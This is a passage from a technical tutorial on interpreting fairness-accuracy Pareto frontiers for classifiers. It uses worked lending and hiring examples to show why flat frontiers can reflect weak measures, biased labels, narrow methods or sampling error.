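# Reading fairness-accuracy Pareto frontiers: what a flat frontier does and does not show

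## What the frontier shows and what "flat" can mean

A fairness-accuracy Pareto frontier compares predictive models on how often their predictions are right and how unequally they treat different groups of people. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use such models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a treatment or bail. Developers can train many versions of a model, plot each version as a point, and discard any version if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The remaining versions form the frontier. It is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, and engineers draw the same kind of curve for other conflicting goals, such as making a bridge both light and strong.

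Most researchers expect the frontier to slope, so that a more equal model makes more mistakes. The survey *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) describes this trade-off as generally accepted but notes a few studies in which it was negligible. Some plotted frontiers are flat, meaning that the gap between groups shrinks while accuracy hardly changes. This matters outside research because, as *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) points out, a discrimination lawsuit raises the question of whether the decision maker could have reached the same goal with less inequality. Whether a flat frontier proves that this was possible depends on what went into the plot.

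### From scores to fairness gaps

The models here are binary classifiers, which sort cases into two classes. Most compute a score for each case, typically an estimate of the probability that the true label is positive, and then compare it with a threshold. A lender might count repayment as the positive label and approve everyone who scores above 0.5. The textbook chapter *Classification* shows that a threshold of 0.5 minimizes expected errors when the true probabilities are known. A lender who minds bad loans more than lost customers would set a higher threshold.

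Every decision then has one of four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is an approved applicant who repays, and a false positive (FP) is an approved applicant who defaults. A false negative (FN) is a rejected applicant who would have repaid, and a true negative (TN) is a rejected applicant who would have defaulted. Suppose a lender tests a model on 1,000 past applicants whose outcomes it knows, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. Group A has 240 true positives, 60 false positives, 60 false negatives and 240 true negatives. Group B has 60, 30, 40 and 270. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that match the true label:

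accuracy = (TP + TN) / all cases = (240 + 60 + 240 + 270) / 1,000 = 0.81

The measures that compare groups use the same counts, taken within each group.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / group size | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / group size | 0.50 | 0.225 | 0.275 |
| True positive rate (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
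| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A group's base rate is the share of its applicants whose true label is positive, so it doesn't depend on the model. The other three rates do, and they are used to compute the three common fairness gaps. A gap of 0 means parity.

- Demographic parity gap = |selection rate of A − selection rate of B| = 0.275
- Equal opportunity gap = |true positive rate of A − true positive rate of B| = 0.20
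- Equalized odds gap = the larger of the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate = 0.20

Definitions of the equalized odds gap vary. Fairlearn, a Python library for assessing fairness, uses the larger difference by default but also offers the mean. *A Theoretical Approach to Characterize the Accuracy-Fairness Trade-off Pareto Frontier* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses the mean, which would give the lender's model a gap of 0.15 instead of 0.20.

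Each frontier is specific to one fairness gap, and it can be flat for one gap and steep for another. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, write that the trade-off depends sharply on the fairness measure, as well as on the data and on how much unfairness the user tolerates. For the lender's applicants, a model that predicted every repayment correctly would have an accuracy of 1 and an equal opportunity gap of 0, so there would be no trade-off between the two. Its demographic parity gap would still be 0.25, the difference in base rates. Removing that gap with the smallest loss of accuracy would mean approving 100 applicants from group B who will default, which would lower accuracy to 0.90.

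### Dominance and a worked frontier

Put the fairness gap on the horizontal axis, with parity at the left edge, and accuracy on the vertical axis. Good models lie towards the top left. Model f dominates model g when

accuracy(f) ≥ accuracy(g) and gap(f) ≤ gap(g), with at least one of the two inequalities strict.

The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model under comparison dominates. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, give this definition for accuracy and the demographic parity gap, and it carries over to any other gap. Here are six invented models for the same lender, with their equal opportunity gaps. M1 is the model from the previous table.

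| Model | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.810 | 0.20 | on the frontier |
| M2 | 0.808 | 0.12 | on the frontier |
| ~~M3~~ | ~~0.795~~ | ~~0.14~~ | M2 is more accurate and has a smaller gap |
| M4 | 0.805 | 0.05 | on the frontier |
| ~~M5~~ | ~~0.805~~ | ~~0.09~~ | M4 is equally accurate and has a smaller gap |
| M6 | 0.802 | 0.01 | on the frontier |

M1 is the highest point on the plot and the furthest to the right. The frontier runs left from M1 through M2 and M4 to M6, which is almost at parity, and drops very slightly along the way. M3 is below the frontier. M5 is level with M4 and slightly to its right. Moving from M1 to M6 reduces the gap from 20 points to 1 and adds eight wrong decisions per thousand applicants.

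Whether this frontier is flat depends on how large a loss the lender would notice. It is flat if the lender decided in advance to treat any loss up to 0.01 as no loss (its negligibility margin), but not if that margin was 0.005. The plot's appearance is a poor guide because it depends on the range of the vertical axis. The four points look level on an axis from 0 to 1, but on an axis from 0.800 to 0.812 the same line drops through two thirds of the picture.

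Published plots also differ in their layout. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, put accuracy on the horizontal axis and the gap on the vertical axis, so a frontier that is flat in the sense used here would look nearly vertical. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, plot one group's prediction error against the other's, so a level stretch means something different.

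### Why no frontier is exactly flat

If two models have the same accuracy and different gaps, the one with the smaller gap dominates, as the example of M5 shows. Two points at exactly the same height can therefore never both be on a frontier, so an exactly flat frontier could have only one point. In *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, Wei and Niethammer (2021) call models like M5 "weakly Pareto optimal", meaning that no rival beats them on both accuracy and gap, though one matches their accuracy and has a smaller gap. The training schemes discussed in the paper guarantee only this weaker property, and Wei and Niethammer remove the dominated candidates before drawing the front.

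If the line still looks level after the dominated models are removed, it may be nearly flat, with differences too small to see. It may also be a different curve that people often call by the same name, which shows the best accuracy available with a gap of at most x.

best(x) = the highest accuracy among models with gap ≤ x

Sakata and Fukuchi use this constrained problem to find points on the frontier, and *What is Fair* (2019) plots the resulting curve, with the fairness constraint on one axis and the maximum achievable accuracy on the other. Unlike the frontier, this curve can be exactly level. For the six models, it is 0.802 from x = 0.01, rises to 0.805 at 0.05 and 0.808 at 0.12, and stays at 0.810 from 0.20 onwards. That last stretch doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by requiring more fairness. If accuracy holds steady while the limit tightens from 0.40 to 0.20, this shows only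 that the most accurate model already had a gap of 0.20.

A frontier can also be nearly flat for part of its length. Tang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, accuracy drops sharply once a classifier's fairness passes a certain point. If nobody trained a model past that point, the plot would show only the nearly flat part, so it matters how close to parity the leftmost model comes. M6, with a gap of 0.01, comes very close. If the lender had stopped at M2, its frontier would have been even flatter but would have supported much weaker conclusions.

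### Flat, collapsed, or not moving at all

A flat frontier has models spread over a wide range of gaps at almost the same accuracy, while a collapsed frontier has shrunk to one point or a tight cluster. If a seventh model reached an accuracy of 0.811 with a gap of 0, it would dominate the other six and be the whole frontier. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, describe a collapsed frontier as what happens when two goals do not conflict and one model is best on both. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) reports a measure called spacing that helps to tell flat and collapsed frontiers apart. Spacing is low when the solutions sit in a single cluster and high when they spread out.

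A frontier can collapse because of the performance measure rather than the task. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) gives an example from survival prediction. Its fairness measure is the discrepancy between predictions for pairs of individuals, not a gap between groups. On the FLCHAIN dataset, six settings of the method were on the frontier when performance was measured with the C-index, which scores how well a model ranks people by risk. Only one of the six remained with the integrated Brier score, which measures the error in predicted probabilities.

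A third pattern is easy to mistake for a collapsed frontier. Suppose three methods reach accuracies of 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, and all three leave the gap at 0.20. The points form a vertical column, the top one dominates the other two, and the frontier is again a single point. But none of the methods closes the gap, so the plot doesn't show how closing it would affect accuracy. A collapsed frontier supports a claim of "no trade-off" only if its single point lies at or near parity on the horizontal axis.

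### Three different frontiers

People use the word "frontier" for three objects, and a flat line means something different on each.

The best achievable frontier covers every possible decision rule for a given population and set of inputs. Wilms and Heitz show that its location depends on the population, the decision maker's values and the fairness measure, not on how the algorithm is built. Sharma and colleagues treat it as the counterpart of the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any model could reach on a given distribution, and propose it as a benchmark for trained models. If this frontier is nearly flat, closing the gap sacrifices little accuracy, at least by the chosen measures and labels.

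The best frontier within a model class covers only rules of a certain kind, such as all neural networks of a given design. Taufiq and colleagues define it as the smallest gap that any model in the class can reach while keeping accuracy at or above a chosen level. Since the class is only part of the set of all rules, its frontier can match the best achievable one but never improve on it. Fallah and colleagues study a legal restriction of this sort, in which a lender may not use separate models for separate groups and so has to fit one model to everybody.

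The empirical frontier appears in nearly every published plot. Someone trains a number of models, measures them on a finite test set and filters out the dominated ones, as *FairPOT* (2025) does with the results of several fairness methods. Points on the empirical frontier differ from the other two frontiers for two reasons. The trained models may fall short of the best in their class, which pushes the points down. The test set is only a sample, which can push them in any direction, including above what is achievable. Taufiq and colleagues show the effect of sampling on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants. They evaluated the same trained model on two test splits and got two visibly different curves, one of which looked worse for accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66.

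An empirical frontier can be flat while the best achievable one is steep. For example, if the best achievable accuracy is 0.80 at parity and 0.86 at a gap of 0.20, a team that trains only crude models, whose best accuracy is 0.80 at every gap, will plot a flat frontier. The plot won't show the six points of accuracy that the best achievable models lose at parity, because none of the team's models reached 0.86.

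Smith and colleagues faced a version of this problem in their work on US property taxes, where unfairness means that owners of cheaper homes pay proportionally more. In each of 2,059 counties, they compared a model with three property features to one with more features. Both accuracy and fairness changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. They caution that their simple linear models may be so far below the frontier that joint gains are not sufficient evidence against a trade-off, so they also tested against the assessments that counties actually use. This still gave joint gains in 229 of the 238 counties with significant changes. The result is good evidence that better data would improve both accuracy and fairness in those counties today but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't show what would happen to an assessor already close to the frontier.

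### Five explanations for a flat plot

An empirical frontier can be flat for at least five reasons, and several can apply at once. Only one of them, that the task has almost no trade-off, justifies concluding that the fairness gap can be closed with little loss of accuracy.

1. The task has almost no trade-off. The best achievable frontier is itself nearly flat, for instance because group-specific thresholds (different cut-offs for different groups) can close the gap by changing a few borderline decisions. Tasks differ widely in this respect. In *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026), halving the disparity in selection rates cost about 2% of accuracy on Adult, a dataset of incomes from the US census, while on COMPAS small improvements went with accuracy losses of nearly 33%.

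2. The measure is weak. Real harm occurs, but the quantity on one of the axes barely responds to it, as happens with plain accuracy when positives are rare. *Classification* gives the example of a rule that predicts "no fatal traffic accident" for every person. The rule is highly accurate and useless for assessing risk, and since it treats everyone alike, its fairness gap is 0.

3. The labels are biased. Accuracy is agreement with the recorded labels, and the true positive rate counts only people whom the records list as positive. If the records wrongly list many creditworthy people in group B as defaulters, those people drop out of group B's true positive rate. A model that reproduces the records can then look both accurate and equal. Equal error rates measured against such a target do no good, as *Classification* observes.

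4. The set of methods is narrow. The developers tried too few kinds of model or training procedure, so that the plot lacks the highly accurate models, the nearly equal ones, or whole stretches in between. Wei and Niethammer show that the most common recipe, which adds a weighted unfairness penalty to the training error, cannot reach the parts of a frontier that bend inwards, whatever weight the developer picks.

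5. Sampling error hides the slope. With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy near 0.8, the standard error of each accuracy figure is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 0.013. The whole drop from M1 to M6 was 0.008. The horizontal positions are shakier still, because group B's true positive rate rests on the 100 people in that group who repaid: at a rate of 0.6 its standard error is about 0.05, as large as the entire gap of M4.

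## Choosing measures that can register a cost

When few people have the positive label, a model can become useless without losing much accuracy. Suppose an employer uses a model to choose which job applicants to interview, and the positive label means that an applicant is qualified. Groups A and B each have 5,000 applicants, with 400 qualified in A and 100 in B. The model makes the following decisions.

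| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, interviewed (TP) | 200 | 20 | 220 |
| Unqualified, interviewed (FP) | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Qualified, rejected (FN) | 200 | 80 | 280 |
| Unqualified, rejected (TN) | 4,500 | 4,880 | 9,380 |

The model classifies 9,600 of the 10,000 applicants correctly, so its accuracy is 96.0%. It identifies 220 of the 500 qualified applicants, a recall of 44%. Recall is 50% in group A and 20% in group B, so the equal opportunity gap is 30 points. That figure is uncertain because group B has only 100 qualified applicants.

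If the employer instead rejects everyone, the decision is right for the 9,500 unqualified applicants, so accuracy is 95.0%. Recall is 0 in both groups, so the gap is also 0. On the frontier formed by these two rules, closing the 30-point gap lowers accuracy by one point. An employer with a negligibility margin of 0.01 would call that frontier flat, even though nobody gets an interview under the rule that closes the gap.

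The small drop follows from the arithmetic of accuracy:

accuracy of the model − accuracy of rejecting everyone = (TP − FP) / all cases = (220 − 120) / 10,000 = 0.01

A perfect model would be only five percentage points more accurate than rejecting everyone, because the base rate here is 5%. Rejecting everyone always satisfies parity, so accuracy on the best achievable frontier for these applicants can't drop by more than five points, regardless of how the decisions affect them.

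### Alternatives to accuracy

The next table repeats the comparison with four other measures. It also includes two more rules that ignore qualifications: interviewing everyone, and assigning 340 interviews by lottery, the same number as the model assigns. The lottery figures are averages over many draws.

| Measure | Model | Interview nobody | Interview everyone | Lottery for 340 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
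| Equal opportunity gap | 30 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 95.0% | 5.0% | 91.9% |
| Recall | 44% | 0% | 100% | 3.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 71.4% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Precision | 64.7% | undefined | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Utility | 160 | 0 | −4,250 | −144.5 |

Recall falls from 44% to 0 when the employer rejects everyone, so it reflects the harm that accuracy missed. But recall reaches 100% when the employer interviews everyone, which also leaves no gap, so a frontier of recall against the gap would consist of that one useless point. Recall works when missed positives are the main harm and something else limits the number of positive decisions. For example, *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes a health authority that can screen at most k% of the population and wants the highest recall within that limit.

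Precision is the share of selected people who are truly positive, TP / (TP + FP). If the employer has exactly 340 interview places, the model fills 64.7% of them with qualified applicants, while a lottery would fill 5%. Fixing the number of places also prevents the employer from rejecting everyone. Without a fixed number, precision has the opposite weakness to recall, because an employer could reach 100% by interviewing only the ten most clearly qualified applicants. Precision among a fixed number suits inspections, scholarships and other decisions with a set budget.

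Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of negatives that the model rejects, here (0.44 + 0.987) / 2. Any rule that ignores qualifications gets 50%, which makes this a reasonable default when nobody has worked out how much each kind of error matters. But it still weights the errors unequally. One missed qualified applicant lowers recall by 1/500, while one wasted interview lowers the share of negatives rejected by 1/9,500, so the missed applicant counts 19 times as much, a ratio set by the base rate rather than by the employer's priorities.

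A cost-weighted utility makes the weights explicit. In a worked example, Wilms and Heitz give the decision maker +1 for each true positive, −0.5 for each false positive and 0 for each rejection. With those values, the employer's model has a utility of 220 − 0.5 × 120 = 160, and rejecting everyone has a utility of 0. The values also determine the threshold. Interviewing an applicant who is qualified with probability p has positive expected utility when p − 0.5(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p is above 1/3. Accuracy is the special case in which both kinds of correct decision are worth the same and both kinds of error are worth nothing. Utility is the best choice when the decision maker can defend the values. If the values are in dispute, drawing the frontier for several sets of values is safer.

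### Differences and ratios

The fairness axis can be just as unresponsive. The employer's model interviews 300 applicants from group A and 40 from group B, so the selection rates are 6.0% and 0.8%. The demographic parity gap looks small, at 5.2 points, but the ratio of the two rates is 0.13, so an applicant from group B is less than a seventh as likely to get an interview as one from group A.

This model is fair by one common cut-off and unfair by another. According to *Fair Enough* (Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021), IBM's toolkit AI Fairness 360 treats differences within ±0.1 and ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 as fair. The model passes on the difference but fails badly on the ratio. Majumder and colleagues got the same split result on a real dataset of student grades. The 0.8 figure goes back to the four-fifths rule, a US employment guideline. Under that rule, as described in *When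 Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026), a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact.

The difference between groups' selection rates is always small when a model selects few people from each group. If no group's selection rate is above 6%, the gap can't exceed six percentage points. A perfect model would interview 8% of group A and 2% of group B, a gap of 6.0 points. The actual model's gap is smaller, so by this measure it is fairer than a perfect model. The ratio of selection rates gives a more sensible ranking, with 0.13 for the actual model and 0.25 for the perfect one.

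Ratios have problems too. If the employer compares rejection rates (94.0% and 99.2%) instead of selection rates, the ratio is 0.95, comfortably above four-fifths, although the difference is still 5.2 points. A ratio is also undefined when nobody is selected. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) prefer differences because these stay between −1 and 1, run into division by zero less often and are easier to interpret. When selection rates are low, I would not trust either number alone, because the difference gives the number of interviews at stake (5.2% of 5,000, or 260) and the ratio gives the relative chance of getting one.

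### One threshold or the whole range of scores

All the gaps so far describe a model at one threshold. If the employer raises the threshold until nobody passes, or lowers it until everyone does, every gap is 0 even though the scores haven't changed. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, add that two models can have similar gaps in approval rates while their worst errors in predicted probability fall on different groups. That matters to lenders, who use the scores for pricing and internal review as well as for the final decision.

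One way to compare whole scores is to look at how the model ranks people across groups. *FairPOT* uses this measure:

ranking gap = |P(a positive from A outscores a negative from B) − P(a positive from B outscores a negative from A)|

If qualified applicants from group A outscore unqualified ones from group B in 95% of pairs, and qualified applicants from group B outscore unqualified ones from group A in 80%, the ranking gap is 15 percentage points. This calculation uses no selection threshold, so most of the pairs may involve people who are far from being selected, and a model can rank the middle of the list well but the top badly. *FairPOT* therefore also includes a version restricted to the highest scores, and gives the example of doctors who examine the 10% of patients at highest risk of a disease that affects 3%.

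Measuring the gap at one threshold is enough if that threshold is settled and the decision is yes or no. If people will act on the scores themselves, or the threshold is likely to change, the frontier also needs a score-based measure.

### More than two groups

With many groups, researchers have to combine several rates into one number. Suppose recall is 50% in four groups and 20% in a fifth. The difference between the highest and lowest recall is 30 points, but the average distance from the mean of 44% is only 9.6 points. If the study includes five more groups with a recall of 50%, the difference between the highest and lowest stays at 30 points, while the average distance falls to 5.4 points even though nothing has improved for the group at 20%.

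Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in another paper called *Fair Enough*, sort these choices by purpose. They recommend extremes, such as the largest gap, when the concern is the worst-treated group, and averages when it is variation across all groups. If the absolute level matters more than equality, they recommend the lowest group's rate itself. Their reporting checklist includes the unit (rate, gap or ratio) and the method of combining, with a reason for each, and the size of each group.

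Group sizes matter because the largest gap often comes from the smallest group. In a group with three positives, changing one decision about a positive moves recall by 33 percentage points. Narla applied group-specific thresholds to models in eight evaluations, one of which used six racial groups. Among 14 combinations of model and dataset with a large initial demographic parity gap, the method appeared to fail in five. Each failure reversed when Narla either set a minimum group size or chose the thresholds on held-out data.

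### Fairness measures that barely respond

Some measures hardly change even when the treatment of groups changes a lot. An early result comes from a 2021 study by Majumder and colleagues, who computed 26 fairness measures on seven datasets, using a logistic regression and two methods for reducing bias, with 25 repeats each. Two families of measures varied very little. Both assign each person a "benefit" of 0 for a false negative, 1 for a correct decision and 2 for a false positive. One family measures how unequal the benefits are among individuals, and the other compares the average benefit of each group.

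Their COMPAS results show that the second family can miss a large gap in true positive rates. Reweighing, which changes the weight of training examples according to group and label, cut the median difference in these rates from 27 points to less than half a point. The between-group Theil index, one of the average-benefit measures, went from 0.002 to 0.001. Both values are far inside the ±0.1 band, and all seven datasets counted as fair by this index.

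In the employer's model, each false positive cancels a false negative in the group's average benefit, so the averages are 0.980 for group A and 0.988 for group B. The index roughly squares this small difference and comes to 0.000008, even though the model has a 30-point gap in recall.

The finding is limited because Majumder and colleagues trained few kinds of model and compared the spread of every measure with the same standard. A measure with tiny values can therefore count as unresponsive even if it halves, though a user who rescaled the axis and dropped the ±0.1 band might get some information from it.

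Brzezinski and colleagues later studied how rare positives affect the more common gaps. They generated every possible set of outcomes for 56 people in two groups, about 553 million in all, and calculated six measures for each. When positives were rare, the equal opportunity gap could take only a few values and was exactly 0 much more often. With only one positive per group, each group's recall is either 0 or 100%, so the gap is either 0 or 100 points. The demographic parity gap kept its wide range of values. In experiments with six kinds of classifier on samples from the Adult income data, equal opportunity also became unstable when positives were few, and demographic parity was steadier. Brzezinski and colleagues acknowledge that treating every set of outcomes as equally likely is a strong assumption, and that using only 56 people may exaggerate how often perfect fairness occurs.

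The demographic parity gap is steady partly because low selection rates keep it small, so its steadiness doesn't make it the better measure for the employer. The equal opportunity gap is noisier, but unlike the demographic parity gap, it reflects the 80 qualified people in group B who were turned away.

Base rates also affect the gaps directly. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) sets out the relationship for selection rates:

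selection rate = false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × base rate

Developers sometimes rebalance a dataset so that half of the examples in each group are positive. If the employer did this to the test set, the model's true and false positive rates would stay the same within each group, but the demographic parity gap would rise from 5.2 to 15.9 points. The group with the higher precision would also change, because precision depends non-linearly on the base rate. Precision is 67% in group A and 50% in group B among the real applicants, but would be 96% and 98% in the rebalanced set. A frontier meant to describe real decisions therefore needs to be computed on a test set with real base rates.

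Equal accuracy is a poor fairness measure for a related reason. The employer's model is 94% accurate in group A and 98% accurate in group B, but group B seems better served only because it has fewer qualified people to miss. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) gives a medical example in which accuracy is 85% in all three groups of patients, yet the errors are life-threatening misdiagnoses in one group and minor over-referrals in another.

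### Levelling down

Even a responsive gap measure doesn't show how the gap closed. Below are three ways the employer could equalize recall, plus blanket rejection for comparison. The numbers of extra or fewer interviews are invented but plausible.

| Rule | Recall in A | Recall in B | Unqualified people interviewed | Accuracy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 20% | 120 | 96.0% | 160 |
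| Lower A | 20% | 20% | 40 | 95.6% | 80 |
| Lower A and raise B | 30% | 30% | 80 | 95.7% | 110 |
| Raise B | 50% | 50% | 250 | 95.0% | 125 |
| Interview nobody | 0% | 0% | 0 | 95.0% | 0 |

Lowering group A's recall to 20% is pure levelling down, because 120 qualified applicants lose their interviews and nobody in group B benefits. Raising group B's recall to 50% gives 30 more qualified people an interview and takes none away. But on a plot of accuracy against the gap, that rule is at the same point as interviewing nobody, and the levelling-down rule dominates it. The frontier runs from the original model to the rule that lowers A's recall and raises B's.

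The same rules give a different frontier when the vertical axis changes. Raising B is the best way to reach parity when the axis is utility, though it lowers utility by 35 units. It beats the original model on balanced accuracy, 73.7% to 71.4%, and the frontier on that axis is a single point. Some of that improvement is unrelated to fairness, because the original threshold wasn't chosen for balanced accuracy.

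Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why maximizing accuracy under a parity requirement leads to levelling down. Changing the decisions the model is least sure about loses the least accuracy. Raising the worse-off group all the way to the better-off group's level loses more, because it means changing decisions about which the model is more confident. Flipping uncertain cases in both groups, against the better-off group and in favour of the worse-off group, therefore achieves parity with a smaller loss of accuracy.

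They ran Fairlearn's introductory example on the Adult data, with slightly larger decision trees, and imposed parity in selection rates, true positive rates and true negative rates in turn. Each time, the worse-off group's rate rose and the better-off group's fell. An example from AI Fairness 360 showed the same pattern. They add that these drops alone don't prove that the harm was avoidable. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision reduced the equal opportunity gap while lowering average recall for every group.

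Helping the worse-off group sometimes requires a loss to the better-off group. If the employer has only 340 interview places, each extra place for group B has to come from group A. A loss that frees up nothing for anyone else needs explaining, but the gap between the groups isn't enough to identify one. Each point on the frontier should therefore come with every group's selection rate and recall, and preferably the numbers of people used to calculate them.

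Developers can also build the concern into the fairness axis. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates, such as a recall of at least 50% in every group. Wilms and Heitz allow fairness scores based on how well the worst-off group does. Lowering A's recall to 20% does not improve such a score, because the lowest recall was already 20%.

### Two tests for a weak measure

The first test is to add three trivial classifiers to the plot: one that selects nobody, one that selects everyone, and one that selects at random at the same rate as the model. Their expected gaps are 0, so they belong on the left edge. Readers can then see how much of the model's advantage over the best trivial classifier remains at the fair end of the frontier.

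share kept = (accuracy at the fair end − trivial accuracy) / (highest accuracy − trivial accuracy)

For the employer's rule that lowers A and raises B, this share is (95.7 − 95.0) / (96.0 − 95.0), or 70%. Accuracy drops by only 0.3 points, but that is 30% of what the model added. The proportional loss is much smaller on the lender's frontier in the previous section. Rejecting all of the lender's applicants would give an accuracy of 0.60, and M6 keeps 96% of M1's advantage over that baseline.

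Partly random rules are worth plotting too. If the employer cancels half of the model's interviews by coin toss, accuracy falls to 95.5% and the gap halves to 15 points on average. Varying the share cancelled produces a straight line from the original model to rejecting everyone. A fairness method whose points lie on or below that line does no better than cancelling interviews at random.

The second test is to deliberately make a model unfair and check that it scores worse on the measures. Suppose the employer keeps the model's decisions for group A and rejects everyone in group B.

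| Measure | Original model | Rejecting all of group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Equal opportunity gap | 30 points | 50 points |
| Demographic parity gap | 5.2 points | 6.0 points |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.13 | 0 |
| Gap in accuracy between groups | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Between-group Theil index | 0.000008 | 0 |

Accuracy doesn't change, because avoiding 20 mistaken interviews offsets the loss of 20 correct ones in group B. The demographic parity gap rises by less than a point, to the value it would have for a perfect model. The Theil index falls to 0, its value for perfect fairness. Only the equal opportunity gap and the ratio clearly indicate a problem.

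Atif and Giudici ran a test of this kind on their new fairness score, which compares how prediction errors accumulate in each group. They simulated 5,000 loan applicants, about 10% from a minority, and added random noise to the minority's predictions only. With logistic regression, the minority's average error rose from 0.052 to 0.110 while the majority's stayed at 0.057. The fairness score should have fallen, but it rose from 0.59 to 0.72, and it also rose for the other three kinds of model. They attribute the rise to the unequal group sizes. A permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times to see what differences chance would produce, detected the harm to the minority's predictions in all four models.

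Altering a model's predictions is a better way to test a measure than altering the training data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes experiments that put controlled biases into training sets, where removing much of one group's data barely changed either group's true positive rate. That flat response could mean that the measure is insensitive or that the model still performed well with less data. A developer who alters the predictions instead can count the extra errors first and then check whether the measure reflects them.

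## Checking the labels behind the accuracy axis

Accuracy measures agreement with the dataset's labels, whether or not they are right. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021) calls this "label alignment" and gives the example of qualified Black loan applicants in the US whom lenders marked as likely defaulters. A model that approves these applicants makes better decisions than the lenders did, but each approval lowers its measured accuracy. Label errors like these can make a frontier show a trade-off that the task doesn't have. Other label errors can make a frontier look ideal when there is a real problem.

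### How biased records create a trade-off

The lender has 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B, and its records show 300 repayers in A and 100 in B. Suppose that group B really has 200 repayers, but the loan officers who supplied the labels listed a random half of them as defaulters. The table compares three rules for group B. In group A, all three approve 240 of the 300 repayers and 60 of the 300 defaulters.

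| Rule for group B | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 80 points | 78.0% | 68.0% |
| Approve 100 people | 80 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 40 points | 76.0% | 74.0% |
| Approve 200 people | 160 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 0 | 74.0% | 80.0% |

The last rule approves 160 repayers from group B, but the records list 80 of them as defaulters, so those 80 correct decisions count as mistakes. With the recorded labels, the three rules form a frontier that drops by four points as the gap closes. With correct labels, the last rule dominates the other two and the frontier is a single point at parity.

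The officers' labeling errors make the accuracy axis wrong but leave the gaps unchanged. These errors were equally common among repayers the model approves and those it rejects, so the last rule's true positive rate in group B is 80% among both the 100 recorded repayers and the 200 real ones.

### When a fairness constraint finds the best rule

The lender could find the best of these rules without ever seeing the true labels. It would require equal true positive rates on the biased records and then choose the most accurate rule that meets the requirement. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that this works under certain conditions:

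- The best possible rule approves the same share of each group and has the same error rate, η, in both, with errors equally likely for everyone. Base rates are therefore equal.
- The labels for group A are right, and the errors in group B turn positives into negatives at random.
- There is unlimited data, and the rule may treat the two groups differently.
- The best rule isn't too error-prone, and group B isn't too large.

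If r is group B's share of the population and ν is the share of its positives that the records list as negatives, the last condition is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

The lender has r = 0.4, η = 0.2 and ν = 0.5, so the left side is 0.28 and the condition holds. The constraint works because a lender that rejects all of group B must also reject all of group A, which means losing many correct decisions in the group with reliable labels. If η were above 0.375, the condition would fail, and the most accurate rule with equal true positive rates on the records would be to reject everyone. The full theorem adds a second inequality to cover data from which some members of group B are missing.

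Equalized odds doesn't work here. The lender's best rule has a true false positive rate of 20% in both groups, but the rate measured on the records is 40% in group B, because 120 of the 300 recorded defaulters get loans. A frontier drawn against the equalized odds gap would therefore show the best rule 20 points from parity. Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity, but in their worked counterexample, positives are missing from group B's data. The lender's data is missing nobody, and selection rates don't depend on labels, so the best rule also meets demographic parity.

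Blum and Stangl call their model stylized and accept that its assumption of equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings. They defend the assumption by pointing to offences that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates.

### Correct labels but biased features

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, make a related argument, but they assume that the labels are correct and place the bias in the features. In their account, test scores or credit files reflect people's real qualities less clearly in a disadvantaged group, so its positives and negatives are harder to tell apart. They measure this separability with Chernoff information, which approximates the best accuracy a classifier can reach. If one group is less separable, the best classifiers for the two groups have unequal true positive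 rates, and equalizing the rates makes decisions about at least one group less accurate.

Their example uses exam scores that follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. In the advantaged group, unqualified candidates average 0 and qualified ones average 4. In the disadvantaged group the averages are 1 and 4. Half of each group is qualified. The best pass mark for the advantaged group is 2, which rejects 2.3% of its qualified candidates. These are the error rates that the distributions imply for the disadvantaged group:

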